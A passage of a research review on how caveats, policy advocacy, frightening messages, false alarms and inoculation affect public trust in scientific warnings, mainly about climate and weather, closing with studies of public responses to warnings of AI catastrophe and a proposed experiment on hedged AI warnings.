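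Even if the average effect is near zero, some caveats may help and others hurt. Dries and colleagues looked for such differences and found none, though 28 experiments are too few to rule them out. Other work suggests that a caveat's effect depends on whether it gives the size of the uncertainty and whether it reveals disagreement among experts.

### Ranges and open-ended doubts about sea level

Lauren Howe, a social psychologist, knew from research on persuasion that confident speakers tend to be the most convincing. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* she explains that she thought forecasts might be an exception because few people expect tomorrow's temperature to match the weather report exactly. In 2013 she and her colleagues showed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction that global warming would raise the oceans by about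 4 feet over the next hundred years. One group read only this prediction, a second also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third read both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Half of the participants then read that storms could "make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways".

A range such as 1 to 7 feet expresses bounded uncertainty, because it shows readers how far off the main figure might be. The storm passage expressed unbounded uncertainty, acknowledging that scientists cannot quantify the full consequences. De Witte (2019) reports in *How uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility* that the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read the full range than among those who read the bare prediction. When the storm passage followed the full range, the share was 4.9 points lower than for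 the bare prediction. The pattern held across education levels and political parties. People who read the full range without the storm passage also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem.

The gain of 7.9 points and the loss of 4.9 are rough estimates. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 196 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points either way, unless very few or very many people report high trust. The 12.8-point gap between people who read the range alone and those who read it with the storm passage is more reliable because it exceeds that margin.

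It is also unclear what people disliked about the storm passage. Giesbrecht reports in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* that the passage made no difference to people who had read the prediction alone or with a worst case. If admitting ignorance by itself reduced trust, it should have done so for them too. The passage also described the sea surging "as high as 20 feet" and suddenly flooding cities, so readers may have been reacting to the frightening description. A cleaner test would use a passage that admits the same ignorance without describing a flood.

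Howe suggested that scientists could highlight uncertainty that has predictable bounds "without overwhelming the public" with what they cannot quantify. This advice is risky for sea level, because many readers thought the IPCC's incomplete 2007 range covered the whole danger. Sea-level experts still find "unquantifiable" uncertainty the hardest kind to communicate, according to Lab Manager's *Assessment of How Climate Scientists Communicate Risk Shows Imperfections*.

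### Numbers and words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest set of comparisons between numerical and verbal caveats. It covers five British experiments, with 5,780 participants, on official statistics and other measured quantities. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. In the unemployment text, one group read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Another group also saw a range, from a minimum of 1,413,000 to a maximum of 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

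Participants rated their trust on scales from 1 to 7. Average trust in the number was 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Average trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. The sentence lowered both kinds of trust, and the range had no detectable effect on either.

The table gives the pooled results of the four online experiments as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

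| Effect compared with no caveat | Range in numbers | Explicit statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers should rely less on a figure they learn is uncertain, so the losses in the second row are partly a sign that they understood. Losing trust in the source is a bigger problem for someone who hopes to warn the same audience again, and the range caused almost no such loss. John argues that openness can mislead, but this result is evidence against extending that argument to ordinary error ranges. However, no caveat in the five experiments significantly raised trust compared with giving no caveat, so the increase in trust that Howe found may be specific to forecasts.

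The verbal statement may have done worse than the numerical range because it contained less information. Like the storm passage, "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess the size of the error, while the range gives it. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of information, an experimenter would need to compare a range in figures with an equally precise range in words.

Readers often fail to notice a mild hedge. In an experiment with 1,200 people, adding "estimated" to a figure did not make it seem less certain. Readers also have trouble judging whether a range is wide. In another experiment, halving or doubling the range around an unemployment figure did not change how uncertain the figure seemed. Pictures may convey the size of the uncertainty better. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) reports an experiment that showed uncertainty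 by blurring the symbols on maps. Slight blurring may not reduce trust, but heavier blurring did, mainly because the map seemed less accurate.

In October 2019, the team tested its caveats on visitors to the BBC News website, who saw one of three versions of an article on the labour market. The first reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, the second that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 readers who answered a short survey found the figure slightly more uncertain when it had a range (d = 0.19). Their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not change significantly. These readers had volunteered and already trusted the statisticians (5.28 out of 7 on average), so the test is weak evidence of how a hostile audience would respond.

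A much larger experiment has since produced nearly the same result. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the numbers but had no effect on trust in their source.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, concluded in its *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine". That is a fair conclusion about statistics on the present, which the experiments tested, but Van der Bles and colleagues cautioned that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. An unemployment figure also comes from a survey with a known margin of error, while a probability of human extinction is not based on any such survey.

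### The IPCC's probability words

The IPCC gives its words for uncertainty fixed numerical meanings. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent, and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. A table in each report explains the scale.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand these words as the IPCC intends. In a 2009 experiment, people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Their answers differed from the official meanings even when they had the table in front of them. Budescu's team later repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in *Nature Climate Change* in 2014. Readers everywhere tended to place the probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC meant.

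This error makes probable dangers sound less likely and improbable ones more likely, so it can either weaken a warning or exaggerate it. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70 percent thinks there is a 30 percent chance of escaping the harm, when the IPCC meant at most 10 percent. The glaciologists' 5 percent chance of an ice-sheet collapse would count as "very unlikely" on the same scale. A reader who takes that phrase to mean 25 percent thinks a collapse is five times as likely as the glaciologists do.

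Readers' interpretations came closer to the IPCC's meanings, and they distinguished the terms better, when the text printed the numerical range beside the words, as in "very likely (above 90 percent)". In an American study published in 2012, people's interpretations of the words alone varied with their politics and their views on climate change, but adding the numbers improved understanding regardless of those views. These experiments measured comprehension, not trust, but they support the same advice as the British ones. The numbers remove much of the ambiguity and add only a few characters, so they are practical even in a short broadcast.

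### Disagreement, error ranges and gaps in knowledge

Schneider complained that news reporting presents uncertainty as disagreement, and experiments suggest that he was right to worry. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study of how people responded to uncertainty about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People tended to find the sources less credible when half of the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. The public knows equally little in both cases, but only disagreement gives people a reason to think that some of the experts must be wrong.

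*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) sorted 48 publications, covering 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, by the kind of uncertainty they tested. The review distinguishes disagreement among experts, error ranges and probabilities, known gaps in knowledge, and the chance that later research will overturn even a well-supported finding. Disagreement accounted for most of the harm, with 17 publications reporting negative effects. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Gaps in knowledge had mixed effects, and too few experiments had tested the last kind to support a conclusion.

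Both of the clearer patterns have exceptions in the review's table. In one set of experiments on chemical hazards, giving a range increased trust but made the source seem less expert. In an experiment on electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. In several of the 17 negative results for disagreement, readers only became less certain, or thought scientists were less certain, which is a reasonable response to hearing that scientists disagree. Counting results this way also gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

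In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) estimated the sizes of the effects from 43 articles covering about 63,000 people. They grouped gaps in knowledge with general tentativeness. The table gives their average effects as d, with an invented ice-sheet caveat to illustrate each kind of uncertainty.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Credibility | Attitudes | Intention to act |
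|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | "Some glaciologists expect no collapse." | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Error range or probability | "The chance is between 2 and 10 percent." | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Gaps and tentativeness | "We know little about how the ice breaks up." | +0.09 | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |

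These effects are all small. The worst, that of error ranges on attitudes, was estimated from only three experiments, and the gain in credibility from admitting gaps is barely statistically significant. Disagreement seems to affect intentions about as much as attitudes, though the estimate for intentions is slightly less certain. The newer figures still suggest that disagreement can lose a warner some support, but they don't show that it is much worse than other caveats, which the earlier count implied.

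The effect of stating uncertainty also depends on the topic. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on a national American sample of 2,247 people. Only disagreement did any harm, and only in messages about climate change, not in those about labels for genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. Climate change is politically contested in the United States, so readers may already have associated mentions of disagreement with one side.

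Trust in a scientist also depends on who disagrees. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which someone disputed a scientist's claim. People trusted the scientist less if the dissenter's expertise was in the subject rather than something unrelated (d = 0.39), and slightly more if the dissenter had a conflict of interest (d = 0.15). But only readers with greater scientific literacy responded to either fact. An industry that recruits prominent scientists from other fields can therefore hope to persuade less scientifically literate readers.

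One reason so many averages are close to zero may be that a caveat has two effects that cancel out. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* notes that admitting uncertainty can make a speaker seem more honest but, at least to some people, less competent. Another reason is that audiences start with different beliefs. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) tested whether caveats lose trust among people who already agree with the evidence and gain it among those who don't, and found that the effect did depend on this match. Two American experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review fit the pattern, since ranges in climate forecasts did more for Republicans' trust than for Democrats'. However, van der Bles and colleagues gave people the same migration figures and did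 not find that the effect depended on their views on immigration.

If the pattern is real, a campaigner who tests a warning on supporters will get the wrong impression. Supporters will prefer the version without caveats, but the doubters the campaigner needs to reach may prefer the one with caveats.

### Messages that turn out to be wrong

In 1988, Schneider worried about what the public would think after a cold summer. Most experiments measure trust before a claim has had time to prove wrong, so they miss one of the main benefits of a caveat. Some experts argued that scientists and officials overstated their confidence during the COVID-19 pandemic and lost public trust when the evidence changed. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that Charlotte Dries began her research in those years, after people she knew started to believe conspiracy theories.

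In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious statement from a public health authority that said a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. When the findings changed, admitting uncertainty in advance protected the authority against a loss of trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust generally fell, but less among people who had first read a message that expressed uncertainty.

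Both messages were reassurances that proved too optimistic. People may react differently to a false alarm, with relief or with resentment at having worried for nothing. Still, the mechanism seems likely to carry over, because in both cases people who hear the caveat know in advance that the speaker might be wrong.

With this protection, a scientist who states the doubts can justify warning of less likely dangers. In the earlier example, where a missed danger did 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, a 10 percent chance that people would ignore the next warning after a false alarm raised the threshold for warning from 5 to about 13 percent. If an honest caveat halved that chance, the added loss from a false alarm would fall from 1.9 to 0.95, and the threshold would be 1.95 ÷ (1.95 + 19), or about 9 percent. The halving is an assumption, because the experiments did not measure whether people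 ignored the next message.

### Limits of the designs

In these experiments, researchers pay or invite people to read a message and then ask them about it. A caveat therefore can't keep the speaker off the evening news or make people scroll past the message. Schneider's bind began with the difficulty of getting a message covered and noticed, so the experiments test only part of it. They can show that people who read a range still trust the scientist, but not that an editor would have kept the range in.

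Most participants also see the caveat only once, from the speaker, and never hear an opponent quote it. The tobacco and oil campaigns took doubts out of context and repeated them for years. An opponent can also present a gap in knowledge as a dispute between experts, the kind of uncertainty most often associated with harm. A caveat that does no damage in a survey might still do some in a public argument, and testing this requires separate experiments on doubt messages.

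Researchers seldom measure what people do, and at most tend to ask what they intend to do. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States on wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. Showing a margin of error made people less likely to say they would wear them. In one version, it also lowered trust in the information in Norway, but the drop in the American trial was smaller and not significant. A caveat can therefore make people less willing to act even where it does not clearly reduce trust. The doubt in these trials was about whether the remedy worked, and doubt about how bad a danger might become could instead make cautious people more willing to act.

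Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026) counts 27 fictitious texts among the 28 experiments in the 2026 meta-analysis. In 18 of them, the supposedly certain version already contained some uncertainty, such as the word "about". This could hide a real effect by making the two versions too similar, though it may matter little for the mildest words, since the British readers did not notice "estimated". *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 different measures of uncertainty in 58 studies, which also makes results difficult to compare.

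Most of the experiments described here used American or British participants, who were often well educated. About 60 percent of the people in the first British experiment had a university-level education, compared with 46 percent of British adults of working age. Guo and colleagues found that caveats lowered credibility slightly in countries whose cultures are less tolerant of uncertainty (d = −0.15) and not in the others. But most of the evidence from the less tolerant countries came from a single study.

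### What each caveat costs

A value of d is easier to judge as a share of an audience. Suppose half the listeners would respond favourably to a warning without the caveat, and their attitudes follow a bell curve. The table shows how many out of 100 would still respond favourably if the caveat had the effect measured in the experiments. The outcomes differ between rows, so the figures show the rough size of the effects but don't strictly rank them.

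| Caveat | Outcome and source | d | Favourable, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 50 |
| Range in numbers | Trust in source, van der Bles and colleagues | −0.03 | 49 |
| Mention of disagreement | Attitudes, Guo and colleagues | −0.12 | 45 |
| Vague statement that the figure may be wrong | Trust in source, van der Bles and colleagues | −0.21 | 42 |

A scientist who gives a range loses almost nobody's trust, and may gain some if the message is a forecast. Saying "it could be higher or lower" loses more trust and tells people less, so a scientist who knows the range has little reason to say it. The effect of admitting that nobody can quantify the consequences is the hardest to estimate. In Howe's experiment, high trust fell by nearly 13 points when this admission followed a full range, with no measurable loss otherwise. No comparable experiment has separated the effect of the admission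 from that of the frightening description that came with it.

A speaker can sometimes be open about expert disagreement in a way that puts off fewer listeners. If most glaciologists put the chance of collapse between 2 and 10 percent, giving that range is more accurate than saying that experts disagree, and it probably puts off fewer people. If they are split between those who expect collapse and those who rule it out, a single range would hide the most important fact about the evidence. An honest speaker then has to mention the dispute and accept that perhaps five listeners in a hundred will respond less favourably.

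## Experiments on alarm, advocacy and doubt, and on warnings about AI

A scientist who states every caveat can still lose an audience by campaigning for a policy or by predicting a disaster that does not happen. Researchers have tested both risks, mostly with messages about climate change and the weather.

### Whether advocacy costs a scientist credibility

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia asked 1,235 American adults to read the biography and one Facebook post of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson. The post promoted an interview about his work. According to Eos, its six versions ranged from stating a finding, that carbon dioxide in the air had recently passed 400 parts per million, to calling for a specific measure, such as limiting emissions from coal-fired power plants. A co-author reported in The Conversation that participants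 found Wilson just as credible when he called for action, or for limits on coal plants, as when he described the evidence. They found him less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* reports that Kotcher concluded climate scientists had "considerable latitude" to advocate. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked. His caution was reasonable because the advocacy tested was mild. Participants never saw the interview, and they rated every version of the post as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated, so keeping quiet about policy would not have won them over.

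The nuclear exception suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy. Beall, Myers and colleagues tested this in *Controversy matters* (2017) with 2,453 Americans, who read an opinion piece by Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The piece gave only information, or also made a proposal that was either mild, such as public warnings, or controversial, such as a legal mandate. Proposing a law requiring annual flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The controversial climate proposal made no difference, and the mild one raised his credibility by 0.29 points.

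Kotcher worked on both experiments, but other groups have reached similar results. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed about 900 people, in a study that a co-author describes in Scientific American. About 70 percent of Germans and a slightly larger share of Americans wanted climate scientists to advocate specific policies. Advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* reports that most people in most of the countries surveyed wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking.

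Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the author slightly more credible when he urged them to do it than when he only gave the facts. In the advocating version, he also admitted that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate, marked some statements as personal opinion and mentioned that he had removed his own tiles. This came close to what Schneider recommended, but the experiment cannot show which part of this version helped. Readers who were less worried about climate change responded less favourably to the advocacy, and the advocating version did not make more people feel called to change their gardens.

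In a 2012 experiment by Anna Rabinovich and colleagues, a persuasive message gained trust when people expected climate scientists to persuade and lost trust when people expected them only to inform. This supports Schneider's advice to declare one's values.

### Protest and party politics

Getting arrested at a protest goes much further than supporting a policy. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling that a scientist either endorsed or joined. Joining the protest did not make the scientist less credible than endorsing it, but a scientist's support did not increase opposition to drilling.

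The experiment did not include a scientist who stayed out of the protest altogether. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*. Their 491 American participants rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures (d = 0.15), but agreed with both about equally. Another 636 people compared a scientist arrested for blocking a train with a colleague who taught and did research. The arrest lowered trust in the scientist's expertise much more than the rallies had (d = 0.63), and it also lowered trust in the scientist's whole field (d = 0.25). Each participant rated both scientists in turn, which may have made the contrast sharper than it would be in ordinary life.

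Protest may still convey urgency. Thürmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which students worried more about climate change after reading that a scientist had been arrested, with no loss of credibility. But those students leaned left and already supported environmental action.

Taking sides between parties seems to be riskier. In 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023) told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Among Trump supporters, belief that the journal was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and the share who asked to read its article on vaccines and new variants fell from 37 to 23 percent. Their trust in American scientists also fell, though much less. The endorsement changed hardly anyone's view of the candidates.

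Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that individual scientists also lose credibility when they post about politics. They showed 1,700 Americans invented academic profiles with political posts based on real tweets. Participants judged a strongly Republican scientist 39 percent less credible than a neutral one, and a strongly Democratic scientist 11 percent less credible. The main results were the same in a second sample of 2,000. Scientists the team surveyed had expected an even larger penalty.

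A scientist who ends a warning with a widely supported proposal therefore risks little. Endorsing a party can lose the trust of the people it is most important to warn, and in Zhang's experiment the endorsement brought almost no benefit.

### Frightening messages

Schneider's "scary scenarios" would be self-defeating if fear made people reject the message. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that dire messages about climate change increased skepticism among people who strongly believed that the world is just. However, their two experiments had only about 140 participants in total.

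Larger studies give less reason to expect a backlash. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on messages meant to frighten people, mostly about health. The messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of d = 0.29, and the team found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. They worked better when they included advice on what people could do about the danger. Such advice is hard to include in warnings about human extinction, because an ordinary listener can do little to prevent it.

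Fear also works better for some purposes than for others. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most. None of the messages made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. If this pattern holds generally, a frightening warning may attract the coverage Schneider wanted without producing much action.

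A scientist who sounds frightened doesn't seem to lose much credibility. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, showed 882 Americans a blog post by an invented professor who was pessimistic, optimistic or neutral about the planet's future. Expressing emotion did not significantly reduce the professor's credibility. The pessimistic professor said "I am extremely scared" and doubted that society could change in time, but he was expressing his feelings, not exaggerating a forecast.

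### False alarms

Weather warnings are frequent enough for researchers to study how people respond to false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer program. One version of the program recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of these were false alarms. A more cautious version recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms, so the extra caution added nine false alarms and only two correct warnings. People trusted the more cautious program less and followed its advice less often, though the effect was moderate.

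Stating the probability may reduce the damage. In an earlier experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), people who received the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who received only a temperature forecast. They also lost less trust in the forecasts as accuracy fell.

The evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Its survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who considered the warnings inaccurate trusted the National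 Weather Service less, which made them less likely to say they would protect themselves.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different false-alarm rates. It estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths from otherwise similar tornadoes where the rate was one standard deviation higher. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the statistical model missed, but deaths are a better measure of how people respond to warnings than survey answers about what they do.

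The dam-failure siren in Carnation, a town in Washington State, had repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again, she would feel a rush of panic but wait to find out whether it was real.

Missed disasters can damage trust more than false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares two volcanoes. People later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although no major eruption followed. In Colombia, the authorities faced lasting criticism for failing to evacuate people near Nevado del Ruiz. False alarms do most harm when people take each alert as a yes-or-no prediction, so the paper recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. Schneider used the image of loaded dice in the same way, to describe the raised risk of hot summers.

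None of these studies measured how likely a single false alarm is to make someone ignore the next warning, so the 10 percent in the earlier calculation remains an assumption. Warnings of a slow or unprecedented catastrophe also give people far fewer chances to learn how reliable the speaker is, though people can check any date attached to the warning. In 2021 David Rode and Paul Fischbeck listed 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since about 1970, and the dates of 48 had passed. They did not test how much each failure reduced trust, but critics can obviously use such a list to cast doubt on later warnings.

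### When an opponent answers

In 2017 John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker published two experiments on what happens when an opponent disputes the evidence. In one, with about 700 Americans, a news article that gave a contrarian and a climate scientist equal space lowered readers' estimates of how much scientists agree. The reduction was larger among supporters of free markets.

They also tested inoculation, which means warning people of a misleading technique before they meet it. About 400 people took part in an experiment that used a real petition rejecting the case for human-caused warming. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees had signed it, few of them climate scientists. Reading about the petition made supporters of free markets less likely to accept that humans cause warming. Some participants first read an explanation of how the tobacco industry had used fake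 experts, illustrated by an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of physicians. The explanation did not mention climate change, yet it cancelled the petition's effect.

Sander van der Linden and colleagues measured the size of the protection in another 2017 experiment, with 2,167 Americans and the same petition. Before and after the messages, they asked people what percentage of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing warming.

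| What people read | Change in estimated agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 97 percent of climate scientists agree | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The 97 percent figure, then the petition | about 0 |
| The 97 percent figure, a general warning about misleading tactics, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97 percent figure, a detailed rebuttal of the petition, then the petition | +13 |

The petition eliminated the effect of an accurate message. The general warning preserved about a third of that effect. The detailed rebuttal preserved about two-thirds, but it requires knowing what the opponent will say.

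Later tests have been less encouraging. In 2023, Tobia Spampatti and colleagues reported testing six kinds of inoculation against real climate disinformation on 6,816 people in 12 countries. The disinformation weakened people's belief in climate change (d = −0.16), and the inoculations gave almost no protection. These messages mostly promoted trust in scientists, accurate thinking, positive emotions and the like, and did not explain a particular trick as Cook's had. The result is therefore stronger evidence against inoculation broadly defined than against Cook's method.

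Protection also fades. In experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, an online game that taught people to recognize manipulation still worked after three months if the researchers kept testing the players, but the benefit faded within two months if they didn't. In 2025 Maertens and colleagues reported five more experiments, with 11,759 people. The effects of written and video inoculations could last a month, the game's effect faded faster, and reminders that refreshed people's memory helped. The oil and tobacco campaigns lasted for decades, so one inoculation would have done little against them.

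Inoculation may also make people suspicious of honest doubt. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham re-examined experiments on inoculation games in 2023 and found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any news false, and did little to help them tell true from false. A campaigner who warns that "industry will exaggerate the uncertainty" may therefore lead listeners to dismiss a scientist whose uncertainty is real. It is safer to include the protection in the caveat. A climate scientist can say that warming could be anywhere between two limits and add that neither limit is zero, which forestalls misleading use of the range without giving listeners a reason to distrust anyone.

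### Whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe often say that these warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

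The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by a similar 0.25 points in the third. Only the second experiment found evidence of distraction, with people rating the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

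The results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or deepfakes. But participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could worry about everything at once. The critics' complaint is partly about newspaper space and legislative time, which are limited. A closer test would be to have people divide a fixed budget between preventing catastrophe and reducing present harms, or to track what editors and legislators drop when they take up existential risk.

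### A survey before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much longer warning. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

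The 89 survey participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it "largely unimpeded". The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent; 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median can jump from 50 to 70 when only a few people move across the 60 percent line.

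| How much people had heard about the topic before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is consistent with newcomers having the most to learn, but it would also appear if they were more easily swayed by any confident speaker. Only two of the experts changed their answers. On average, participants became more worried and also more confident in their estimates, with confidence rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

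The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing any talk on the subject and answering the same question twice. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Before it began, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a 2023 poll of American voters. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 had no matching second answer, and the talk may have impressed them less than it did the others. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and helped write up the results. The paper acknowledges many of these limits, including possible social pressure to report a higher risk.

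Even so, at this event a stark warning did not repel a sympathetic audience when someone else presented the counterarguments on the same stage. The event can't show whether the warning would have done better or worse if Soares had included more of the doubts in his own talk.

Campaigners hope that convincing people AI is more dangerous than they thought will also win their support for regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*) found in a representative American survey from 2023 that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems. But this is a correlation, and people who already distrust technology companies may both rate the risks higher and favour regulation.

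### An experiment on caveats in AI warnings

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares compared a hedged warning with an unhedged one. An experimenter could test Schneider's bind for AI by giving randomly assigned groups the same short warning from the same invented researcher, varying only how the researcher deals with doubt.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| No doubt | "If companies build AI far more capable than people, it will wipe us out." |
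| Bare possibility | "… it could wipe us out." |
| Range | "… I think there is a 5 to 20 percent chance that it will wipe us out." |
| Open-ended doubt | "… it could wipe us out, and nobody can calculate how likely that is." |
| Disagreement | "… I think it could wipe us out, but many of my colleagues disagree." |

Half of each group would then read an opponent's reply, which would use the caveat as a reason to wait or, if there was no caveat, attack the speaker's certainty. A month later everyone would answer the same questions again, some after reading that a powerful new AI system had appeared without causing a disaster. This experiment would test caveats, opposition and false alarms together, which researchers have mostly studied separately.

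The experimenter should measure trust in the speaker, perceived danger and support for a specific law. A behavioural measure would also help, such as whether people choose to read more from the speaker, as Zhang did with vaccine articles. The speaker could be a university researcher in half the messages and an employee of an AI company in the rest, because people may suspect the two of different motives. Journalists should also choose which version they would publish. Alabrese and colleagues asked 135 journalists a similar question.

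Such a study would need to be large. In the earlier meta-analysis, mentioning disagreement shifted attitudes by d = 0.12. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two versions, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.12² ≈ 1,090 people.

Testing whether a caveat weakens a warning more when an opponent replies is harder, because it means comparing two differences. If the extra loss were also 0.12, each group would need about 2,180 people. Five versions, each with and without a reply, would require almost 22,000 participants, about twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

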